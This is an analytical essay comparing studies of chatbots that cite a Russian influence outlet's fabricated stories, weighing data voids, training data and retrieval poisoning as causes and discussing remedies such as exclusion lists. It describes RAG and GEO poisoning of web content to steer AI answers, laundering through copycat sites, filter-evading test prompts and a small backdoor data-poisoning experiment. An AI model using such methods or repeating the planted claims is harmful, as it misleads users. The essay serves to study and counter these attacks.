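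The wording of a question can greatly affect which sources a chatbot uses. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with questions about the war in Ukraine. The chatbots used material from sources attributed to the Russian state in just over 10 percent of answers to neutral questions and almost a quarter of answers to malicious questions, which were written to draw out such material. ISD measured the use of Russian sources, not agreement with them, so its figures are not directly comparable with the 16.6 percent. But a wording effect of that size would matter a great deal to the Demos result.

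It is hard to say how leading the Demos questions were without their exact wording. Nilsson-Julien writes that the researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini "about allegations" of the meat trade, which could describe any of the three kinds of question. Demos had a good reason to build its questions from the foundation's claims, because someone who has seen one of these stories on Telegram may well ask a chatbot whether it is true, and may repeat the story's details in the question. The study is more useful as a test of what chatbots tell that person than as a measure of what they tell the public about Ukraine.

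Questions built from false claims do not always produce a high rate either. Alyukov and colleagues based all thirteen of their questions on Russian disinformation. Five came from an earlier audit by NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sources and tests chatbots, and five more copied details so obscure that no fact-checker had dealt with them. The researchers typed the questions into the ordinary web versions of the four chatbots in Manchester and Bern on 22 April 2025. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported the disinformation. The test was small, covered different claims from those Demos used, and had a stricter definition of support, which lowers the figure. Even so, the low rate makes it unlikely that the choice of subject explains the whole Demos result.

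NewsGuard's own results were much worse. Its audit of claims from the Pravda network found that chatbots repeated disinformation in 34 percent of answers, refused to answer in 18 percent and debunked the claim in 48 percent, according to Ridl, a site that publishes analysis of Russia. Ridl thinks different methods most likely explain the gap between this audit and the study by Alyukov and colleagues. They also criticise NewsGuard for using prompts designed to get past safety filters and for not publishing its full set of prompts or its rules for sorting answers.

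### The matching NewsGuard figure

flyingpenguin also points out that a NewsGuard audit of falsehoods about Australia's 2025 election produced the same figure, 16.6 percent. The country and the subject were different, so the blog suggests that the design of such tests may be at fault. If asking a model leading questions about any false story gives about one bad answer in six, the result reveals little about the foundation.

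NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the falsehoods in its Australian audit 16.6 percent of the time. Senator Paterson's *Pro Russian influence operation targeting Australia in lead up to election*, which reproduces an article by the Australian broadcaster ABC, says the audit tested ten chatbots on ten false narratives with 300 prompts. That is three prompts per narrative for each chatbot, which matches NewsGuard's usual method of asking one neutral, one leading and one malicious question. Fifty answers contained false information, 233 debunked the false narrative and 17 gave no information.

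The match to a tenth of a point is mostly luck, because a sample of 300 answers is too small for it to mean much. If the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way, so the same chatbots could easily have scored 13 or 20 percent on another set of questions. The true margin is wider, because thirty answers concerned each narrative and so were not independent.

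NewsGuard's other audits are stronger evidence against the idea that the design fixed the result at about one in six, because the same three kinds of prompt have produced very different rates. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), false information appeared in 18 percent of answers in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. In 2025, the rate was 57 percent for Inflection, 17 percent for Gemini, and lower still for Claude. Axios attributes part of the change between years to the chatbots, which more often declined to answer questions about news and politics in 2024.

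For their headline figures, NewsGuard counted answers that repeated a falsehood, while Demos also counted answers that treated the foundation as a legitimate voice in a debate. NewsGuard has also sometimes changed what it counts. In its *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), a 24 percent failure rate on claims from the Pravda network includes refusals to answer. If refusals were counted in the Australian result, it would rise from 16.6 to about 22 percent and no longer match the Demos figure.

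The coincidence is therefore poor evidence of a fault, but the suspicion is reasonable. Demos could have tested it by also asking the models about equally lurid claims that it had invented and that appeared nowhere online. If the models had endorsed those claims just as often, their tendency to agree with the question would explain most of the result, whereas a much lower rate would make the foundation's articles the more likely cause. That tendency would not explain the links to the foundation's material, because a false claim in a question does not supply a web address.

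### The companies' replies

OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that it had since retired the model Demos used, GPT-4.1 mini, which it said was available only to developers and not in ChatGPT. This is a fair objection to headlines about "chatbots", since ChatGPT adds OpenAI's own instructions and filters. But OpenAI did add GPT-4.1 mini to ChatGPT in May 2025, partly as a fallback for free users who had reached their limit on a larger model. Businesses also build products on cheap models of this kind, and their customers may not know which model they are using.

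OpenAI told The Observer, according to InternetUA, that ChatGPT draws on a wide range of public sources, cites them openly and filters harmful content. Citing the foundation openly helps only readers who know that it is a Russian influence outlet. OpenAI also said that it had teams working to disrupt covert influence operations.

Mistral similarly distinguished the "raw" model in the study from Vibe Work, its ready-made assistant, which has built-in reasoning and checks the context of a request. The assistant may well do better, but Mistral does not appear to have published results on the same questions. Vibe also complied after repeated requests in the Reporters Without Borders test, so these features are not a complete defence.

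Mistral models other than the small one from 2025 have also performed poorly. An Estonian benchmark described in The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* tested how well models recognise and reject Russian propaganda without web search. Claude models took the top places, while Mistral's, including the newer Medium 3.5, finished in the bottom third. A Claude model graded the answers, which could have favoured other Claude models, although experts from the Estonian organisation Propastop checked the grading. The Decoder says the ranking agrees with a NewsGuard study in which Mistral had a steady misinformation rate of 36.67 percent. That figure probably represents only 11 answers out of 30, so it is less precise than the two decimal places suggest.

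Anthropic made no public statement, but a person familiar with the company told Nilsson-Julien that its threat intelligence team works to detect and disrupt foreign influence operations. The person added that Claude should present a wide range of perspectives, especially when a source may have an agenda. This approach is sensible for a question such as how Ukraine should negotiate with Russia, but it works badly for the claim that Ukrainian shops sell human meat. Miller complained that models treat such claims as "legitimate parts of a debate", and presenting several perspectives on this one comes close to doing that.

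Google and xAI had not replied when Nilsson-Julien's article appeared. Google could have made much the same point as OpenAI about the age of its model, but xAI had a weaker case for doing so because Grok 4.20 was the newest of the four models she names.

### Newer models and consumer products

Consumer chatbots have generally done better in other tests. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested them on falsehoods from foreign influence operations. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while the AI summaries shown above search results did worse. Search engines have to produce these summaries almost instantly and at very low cost, which probably favours small models and a quick reading of whatever pages come up. In that respect, the models in the Demos study may be more like search summaries than like the best chatbots.

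The difference matters because people see search summaries without choosing to ask an AI system anything. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video linked to Russia accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its falsehoods. The case does not involve the foundation's articles, but it shows that large companies' current AI products can still repeat a new Russian story before reliable coverage is available.

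For *Experiment* (2025), journalists at the Latvian investigative centre Re:Baltica asked several chatbots about Russian speakers in the Baltic states. ChatGPT, answering in Latvian, used an article from the foundation's website as one of its sources. The chatbots' answers to this question did not directly contain propaganda, so this was a milder failure than GPT-4.1 mini's answer about meat. But the question was about an ordinary political subject, and ChatGPT is the consumer product that OpenAI says Demos did not test.

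The largest study, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), describes an automated test of five leading models with 6,000 questions and nearly 90,000 answers. Software generated the questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news reports about Ukraine. Fewer than 10 percent of answers to the propaganda-based questions agreed with the Kremlin's narrative, and the share was lower for questions based on ordinary news. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

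Greene and Shapiro say that earlier studies overstated the problem mainly because they were too small, but a small sample is as likely to understate a rate as to overstate it. The choice of questions is a better explanation, and they also criticise "scary anecdotes drawn from opaquely selected questions". Their own broad selection could understate the problem, because a model may do well across thousands of questions about familiar Kremlin themes and still fail on a bizarre story that only the foundation has published.

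The GDI brief, published in October 2026, concentrates on subjects of that sort. GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims, and both repeated the claim in about 70 percent of them. Of the answers that repeated the claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60 percent and Mistral in 20 percent. Claude thus repeated a claim without any specific warning in about 28 percent of all its answers, and Mistral in about 57 percent. These answers roughly correspond to the first Demos class, and both models did worse than the Demos average.

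Newer models are therefore not necessarily safer with obscure stories. GDI chose questions that lacked reliable coverage, which makes its test harder than everyday use, and some of the claims it tested were contested rather than clearly false. But reliable coverage is also largely missing for the foundation's stranger accusations. A leading chatbot is unlikely to give the foundation's version of events in response to a general question about the war, but the risk is higher when someone asks about the details of one of its stories. The current risk can't be estimated from the 16.6 percent in the Demos test, because that figure depends too much on the test's questions and older models.

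## Why AI models cited it

Demos thinks the models cited the foundation because somebody set up its pages for AI systems to find and trust. Another possibility is that the foundation's subjects are so obscure that a search turns up little else, a problem known as a data void. The models may also have learned the stories in training and could have repeated them without searching.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If deliberate targeting was the cause, the foundation's pages should differ from ordinary websites in ways that help AI systems find them, and models should cite them even on subjects that reputable outlets cover well. If data voids were the cause, models should cite the foundation mainly on subjects that nobody else covers, and less often once reliable articles appear. If the stories came from training data, they should appear in answers even with web search switched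 off, but that data could not include stories published after the developer stopped collecting it.

More than one explanation can be true. A page designed for AI systems will do best when no other pages compete with it, and a model that has partly learned a story may be more likely to rely on a page that repeats it. How much each factor contributed affects which remedies would work. Blocking a website does not remove stories a model has already learned, and even if better reporting covers one invented subject, the foundation can invent another.

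### What Demos measured

The Demos team questioned the models and also audited the foundation's web pages. Miller writes that the pages were "systematically configured for machine retrieval". Ninety-eight percent of the audited pages permitted AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, to extract unlimited text. Miller also thinks that models wrongly treat the articles' research-like style as a sign of authority.

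Miller calls this RAG poisoning and distinguishes it from attacks on training data. It works through the live web, so a page can affect answers as soon as a search finds it.

The techniques come from generative engine optimisation (GEO), the business of getting content into AI answers. GEO grew out of search engine optimisation, which does the same for ordinary search results. Miller counts more than 50 GEO companies and gives a projection that the market will grow from $1.01 billion in 2025 to over $17 billion by 2034, or about 37 percent a year. Hannah Perry, who co-wrote the study, told Nilsson-Julien that marketers publish new material about brands specifically for AI systems, or edit what is already on Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia.

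The same methods can spread falsehoods. *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) describes how researchers at Lasso Security influenced AI answers by manipulating public web content, without changing the models. This makes the Demos account technically plausible. Miller told Nilsson-Julien that Demos was not accusing GEO companies of working for states, but that a hostile state could easily adopt the methods these companies are developing. There is no public sign that the foundation hired a GEO company.

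Demos also found that the models cited the operation's content through 437 different links. Miller calls the technique behind this "synthetic laundering", in which a group of sites repeats and cites the same material so that one source looks like many. The foundation's false story about Moldovan criminals spread this way in August 2025, when VT Foreign Policy republished it under another writer's name.

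Copies of a story may fool a model even more easily than a person, because a model often sees only a few passages from a search, without most of the surrounding page. If four out of five passages tell the same story under different names, the model may treat them as independent confirmation.

However, 437 is the number of links, not publishers, and one website can account for dozens of links. The number of separate sites, and how many of them copied from the foundation, would better measure how far the laundering went.

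### The page setting

The 98 percent figure almost certainly refers to a setting called "max-snippet:-1". According to the blog flyingpenguin, the Demos report treats this setting as a strong signal of deliberate targeting. The blog objects that a standard plugin for WordPress, the most widely used website software, adds the setting automatically. It says Demos's own announcement of the study and the Euronews article about it also have the setting.

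The setting is a short instruction in a page's code that tells search engines how many characters of the page they may quote in their results. A value of minus one means there is no limit. Google also applies the limit to the text it uses for its AI summaries, so Demos's description has some basis. But the setting does not give crawlers access to a website, which a separate file controls, and it does not raise a page's ranking. Google can usually quote a page without the setting too, and then chooses the length itself.

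Other pages support the blog's main point. The setting appears on the web page for Demos' *Epistemic Security* (2026), a report on Britain's information environment, and on a Demos job advert, *Associate Director (Digital Policy)*. It is also on the page for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Lessons in Extremism Prevention for Countering Hybrid Threats*, although that institute investigates Russian propaganda. Yoast SEO, a plugin used by millions of WordPress sites, adds the setting automatically.

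The page for the Cambridge Centre for Geopolitics' *Navigating the results of Taiwan’s 2026 elections* (2026) also runs on WordPress but sets no such permission. The setting is therefore some evidence of which software a site's owner installed, but very little evidence of why they installed it.

The setting is weak evidence that the foundation was targeting AI systems. Suppose every website that targets AI systems uses it. If half of ordinary websites use it too, finding it on the foundation's pages doubles the odds that the foundation was targeting AI systems. If four in five ordinary websites use it, the odds rise by only a quarter. Demos needed a comparison group, such as the websites of real human-rights organisations, to estimate how common the setting is on ordinary websites.

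A plugin normally applies the same setting to every page of a site, so the 98 percent figure may reflect one choice per website, or no conscious choice at all, rather than many separate decisions.

### Other evidence of targeting

This criticism does not apply to the 437 links or the style of the articles, because neither depends on the page setting. Both help explain why an AI system might find the foundation's stories and treat them as credible, but they are weaker evidence that anyone designed the stories for AI systems, because both techniques also work on people.

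The dates also suggest that the foundation developed its methods for human readers. It was already using alarming statistics and the language of human-rights groups in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its network of friendly journalists and fake news sites helped spread stories on X and Telegram, where people were the obvious audience. The foundation may have adapted these methods for AI systems later, but it did not need to do so for AI models to cite it.

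One of the Demos researchers told Nilsson-Julien that the Russians had surrounded the documents with "hundreds of little technical details" that made them more visible. If so, some of those details may be better evidence than the snippet setting. Features that serve no purpose for human readers would be hard to explain innocently, as would a sudden change to old pages after chatbots became popular. Miller's summary mentions neither, but archived copies of the website could show whether the pages changed.

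There is better evidence that other Russian groups want to influence AI systems. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes leaked documents with a plan to "create an alternative information ecosystem" and shape the information AI systems would later have about the origins of the war, Ukraine's conduct and Western support. This makes Demos's suspicion more reasonable but doesn't confirm it, because the plan came from a different operator.

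flyingpenguin is therefore right about the setting but has not shown that Demos's explanation is wrong. The blog offers a "boring" alternative, that the models remembered the stories from training, and this also needs evidence.

### Search or training

Demos could have tested the training explanation by asking the models the same questions with web search off. If the models had endorsed the foundation's stories just as often, its web pages could not have been the immediate cause. According to flyingpenguin, the researchers did not do this.

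DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) audited Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, and found propaganda from sources close to the Russian state. But developers filter the archive first, and a model does not retain every document it is trained on. The audit therefore shows how the foundation's articles could have reached the models, but it does not establish that they did.

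DFRLab also cites experiments from October 2025 in which Anthropic and two British institutes compromised a model with only 250 malicious documents. This is worrying because the foundation and its partners could easily publish that many pages. But the experiments trained models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. Getting a model to present a story as true when the rest of its training data contradicts it is probably much harder.

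Publication dates can also help show whether a model learned about an article in training or by searching. OpenAI's training data for GPT-4.1 mini ends in mid-2024, so that model could have learned about a foundation article from 2025 only by searching. Demos could compare each model's results on those of its ten articles published before and after the model's training data ends. If a model did no worse on the later articles, training would be an unlikely cause.

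The links in the answers are the best evidence that the models found the foundation's articles by searching. When GPT-4.1 mini cited a foundation article for the story about soldiers' bodies, it had very probably just retrieved it. It is harder to tell whether search was the source when an answer repeated a claim without a link.

AI models do not always use web search when it is switched on. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, by Strauss, Yang and colleagues, examined about 14,000 real conversations with AI systems that could search the web. Google's Gemini fetched no online content for 34 percent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o fetched none for 24 percent. At those rates, a model that gave 600 answers in the Demos test would have written roughly 140 to 200 of them without opening a web page. The Demos test used different models and questions, so the true number could be much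 higher or lower.

A model may have searched the web even when its answer contains no links. Strauss and colleagues found that Gemini provided no clickable source in 92 percent of its answers. In GDI's own test, Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so GDI's researchers had to read the text of the answers to work out which sources the model had used.

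Even a link does not show that the page caused the chatbot's answer. In the test of four chatbots by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini endorsed false claims more often than the others but never cited the Pravda network. Only four of the 21 answers that supported disinformation used Pravda links to do so, so the other 17 must have had another cause. The chatbots may have found the claims on different websites, learned them in training or accepted the question's premise. Some of the answers in the Demos study could have had the same causes.

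### Evidence for data voids

Alyukov and colleagues designed *LLMs grooming or data voids?* to compare two explanations for why chatbots cite Pravda sites. In "grooming", Russian actors flood the web with false stories in the hope that AI developers will train on them. The researchers reasoned that successful grooming would make chatbots cite Pravda sites in response to many kinds of question, while data voids would cause the citations to cluster on obscure subjects.

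Ten of the questions came from NewsGuard's audit or from obscure pro-Kremlin stories, such as a claim that the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Three general questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, served as a comparison.

The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 of the 416 answers, or 8 percent:

| Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda sites |
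|---|---|---|
| General, widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
| Obscure details from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

This fits the data void explanation well, but data voids don't explain why the chatbots differed. Microsoft's Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, and Grok gave the other six. ChatGPT and Gemini faced the same gaps in reliable coverage and cited no Pravda sites. A data void makes a bad source easier to find, but a chatbot's search engine and filters still affect whether it uses that source.

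The test also has less bearing on the Demos explanation than flyingpenguin suggests. Alyukov and colleagues mainly argued against the idea that Russia had corrupted the models' training, whereas Demos thinks the problem is retrieval. Pravda pages designed for retrieval would probably also do best on obscure subjects, where few other pages compete with them.

Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a disinformation campaign could deliberately target data voids. They doubt that the Pravda network does, because it mostly translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the subject. That argument does not apply to the foundation, which publishes its own investigations into events that never happened. Others have little reason to write about such events, so each invented story creates a new data void.

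Manipulation and data voids overlap more than they first seem to. GDI describes data voids as blind spots that adversaries "can create and exploit". In Lawfare's examples, names such as the "My Legacy" superyacht and the "Vuni Palace" hotel and casino have become linked online to Storm-1516's false claims that Zelensky bought them. Few other people had written about either in connection with Zelensky, so a search for his name with either one is likely to turn up the invented story. NewsGuard tested ten leading models on the corruption stories, and several repeated them as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites.

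GDI's October 2026 test focused on data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated the contested or false claims at about the same rate but handled them differently. When GDI asked whether Russia had captured the village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. In one of its answers, Mistral answered "yes" and cited only the ministry's claim as evidence.

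Claude also read more sources than Mistral, including more Russian state-aligned and sanctioned ones, but used fewer of them in its answers. So reading a propaganda site did not necessarily make an answer worse. GDI says citing such a site is not necessarily a problem if the model names it and puts the claim in context.

GDI's results show that these two models often repeat false claims when reliable coverage is missing. The headline figures cover only these data voids, so they do not show how much better the models do when reliable coverage exists. A more convincing test would ask the models about a new foundation story before and after a well-known fact-checker publishes a correction. If data voids are the main cause, the answers should improve sharply.

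### Why the rates differ

The published rates range from 5 to about 70 percent, mainly because the researchers asked about different things and counted different answers as failures.

| Study | Answers | Subjects | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demos | 3,000 from five models | Claims from ten foundation articles | Endorsing a claim, repeating it uncritically or treating the foundation as a legitimate source | 16.6% |
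| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 from four chatbots | Well-known and obscure Russian claims | Confirming a false claim | 5% |
| GDI | 128 each from two models | Contested or false claims with little mainstream coverage | Repeating a claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |

Different definitions explain much of the gap. GDI counted Claude's careful answer about Volnoye as repeating the claim, but Alyukov and colleagues would not have counted it as support. GDI also reports how often the models presented a claim as true, which is closer to the stricter definition. Claude did so in 28 percent of the answers that repeated a claim, or about 20 percent of all its relevant answers. Mistral did so in 48 percent, or about 34 percent of all its relevant answers.

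These figures are still several times higher than 5 percent, probably mostly because the studies covered different subjects. Every GDI question concerned a data void, while Alyukov and colleagues included claims that journalists had debunked many times. GDI also tested more recent models, but that cannot easily explain the worse results, since newer models should generally be better at judging sources.

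The Demos and GDI rates differed even though both sets of questions concerned obscure stories. A model can reject the absurd claim that human meat is sold in Ukrainian shops, even if it finds no article debunking it. The capture of a small village is believable, because dozens of real villages have changed hands during the war. Plausible false claims may therefore be more dangerous in a data void than lurid ones.

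The wording of the questions also matters. According to flyingpenguin, NewsGuard confirmed to the Swiss newspaper NZZ that it had written prompts so that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in the question. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain yes-or-no questions, which are easier to answer "no".

In November 2026, NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga published a much larger study, of 18,263 AI answers about Latvia's election. Its size makes chance matter much less than in the smaller tests. But Latvian journalists cover a national election every day, so most questions about it should not involve a data void. The results, like those of the large automated study by Greene and Shapiro, are therefore better evidence of how AI models answer ordinary political questions than of how they answer questions about the foundation's invented crimes.

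### Exclusion lists

The most direct remedy is to give AI systems a list of websites not to use. DFRLab says a developer can limit retrieval poisoning by blocking the offending web address when the model answers, whereas harmful material in the training data would require expensive retraining. A list would therefore be most useful if search is the main reason models cite the foundation.

GDI tested this idea on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, but for only one when GDI used it. The list did not noticeably change how often Claude agreed with the claims, which was in 10 of the 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other.

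That result suggests that blocking websites may not solve the problem, but with only 34 answers in each condition, even a fall by half could have been due to chance. Claude may also have found the same claims on sites that were not on the list, as would be expected with synthetic laundering. Or it may have agreed for reasons unrelated to the listed sites, such as its training or the wording of the question. GDI itself calls exclusion lists a "partial solution".

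The foundation would be easy to add to a blocklist because its EU sanctions entry includes its web address. Copies of its articles on other sites would be harder to catch. A chatbot that blocked the foundation's site in August 2025 could still have found the Moldovan story on VT Foreign Policy, and new fake news sites cost little to set up. Somebody would have to update the list constantly and decide whether to block a whole site for republishing one foundation article.

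Lists also give power to the people who compile them, because a wrongly listed website could disappear from AI answers without its owner or readers knowing. GDI already compiles exclusion lists for advertisers, and the British opinion site UnHerd complained in 2024 that GDI had listed it because of articles on transgender issues. A system built to block the foundation could later block legitimate outlets. Developers could reduce the risk by publishing their lists and letting website owners appeal.

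A complete block would also make it harder to investigate the foundation. A journalist who asks what it has accused Ukraine of needs the chatbot to read its articles. For such requests, warning that the articles come from a sanctioned Russian influence outlet would be more useful than leaving them out. The warning would also disclose the sanctions, which 30.9 percent of answers in the Demos study did not do.

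### Filling the gaps

Alyukov and colleagues prefer remedies that address missing information. Search engines could detect when a query hits a data void, show a warning and pass that warning on to the chatbots that use their results. Some already show such warnings, but inconsistently. The researchers also want search companies to work with news organisations to fill likely gaps before people ask about them.

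This could work well for recurring themes such as biological laboratories. It is less promising for the foundation, because nobody can predict which crime it will invent next. A correction may also come too late, especially for a story released during voting, like the false video about James Talarico that the Council on Foreign Relations discussed. Journalists have good reasons not to publicise every obscure accusation. A reasonable compromise might be a database of short corrections that AI systems could search but newspapers would not feature prominently.

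Better models could help even where no correction exists. Without an article debunking the meat story, a chatbot could still find that every account of it leads back to one organisation and that no laboratory has tested the meat. Claude's answer about Volnoye did a simple version of this. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) found that popular chatbots were better than search engines at not spreading falsehoods uncritically. Both had access to much the same web, so the chatbots' judgement probably made a difference.

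Alyukov and colleagues also ask AI companies to publish combined data on how people use chatbots and to give outside researchers more access. This would help show how often people ask about the foundation's stories, which these studies can't measure because researchers chose the questions. If almost nobody asks about them, improving the answers is less urgent than the test results suggest.

### Demos's recommendations and the objections

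Miller and colleagues address their recommendations to government, AI companies and civil society. They argue that protecting Britain's information environment now requires securing AI systems as well as the wider web. According to the blog flyingpenguin, they want platform regulation to cover large language models and call for "black-lists" of harmful sources. The blog objects to that word as racist and notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre stopped using it in 2020. The wording could easily be changed without affecting whether such lists work.

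In August 2026, Demos made broader proposals, calling for the next British government to coordinate action across departments, update regulation and revitalise trusted and local news. Better-funded newsrooms could reduce some data voids, although they would still have little reason to investigate invented subjects, such as nonexistent meat factories. Britain also has a new National Centre for Information Defence. Chatham House's *In the UK’s fight against foreign disinformation* (2026) calls the centre vital but argues that the country must also make better use of its existing resources.

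Regulation could give AI companies a reason to fix problems that drive away few customers. But badly designed rules might lead companies to make their chatbots refuse difficult questions about the war. That would lower the rate of false answers in a test while making chatbots less useful to people who want to check a rumour. Requiring companies to disclose when a chatbot uses a known influence outlet as a source would be narrower and probably easier to enforce.

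Another objection is that alarming studies help the Russians. flyingpenguin calls a British report that says "the junk works" an advertisement for its producers. Alyukov and colleagues argue more carefully that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and that panic about disinformation can lower trust in the media and increase support for repressive policies. These are good reasons for researchers to describe their results precisely, but not to keep quiet about a real fault in a widely used product.

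flyingpenguin also questions who paid for the study. The blog says that Will Perrin funded it, and points out that he helped to devise the "duty of care" behind Britain's Online Safety Act and chaired the coalition that campaigned for the law. It accuses him of paying for unproven claims in order "to push state censorship". The blog is the only source for the funding claim, and its conclusion about his motive goes well beyond the facts it gives.

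If the funding claim is correct, readers should know about the funding, because Perrin has long supported the kind of regulation the study recommends. The funding would not change the fact that an OpenAI model cited a foundation article as evidence for the claim that Ukraine sells human meat. It matters more for the researchers' judgements, such as how they sorted answers and their decision to treat a common page setting as a sign of intent. Other researchers could check those decisions if they had the full set of questions, answers and audited pages.
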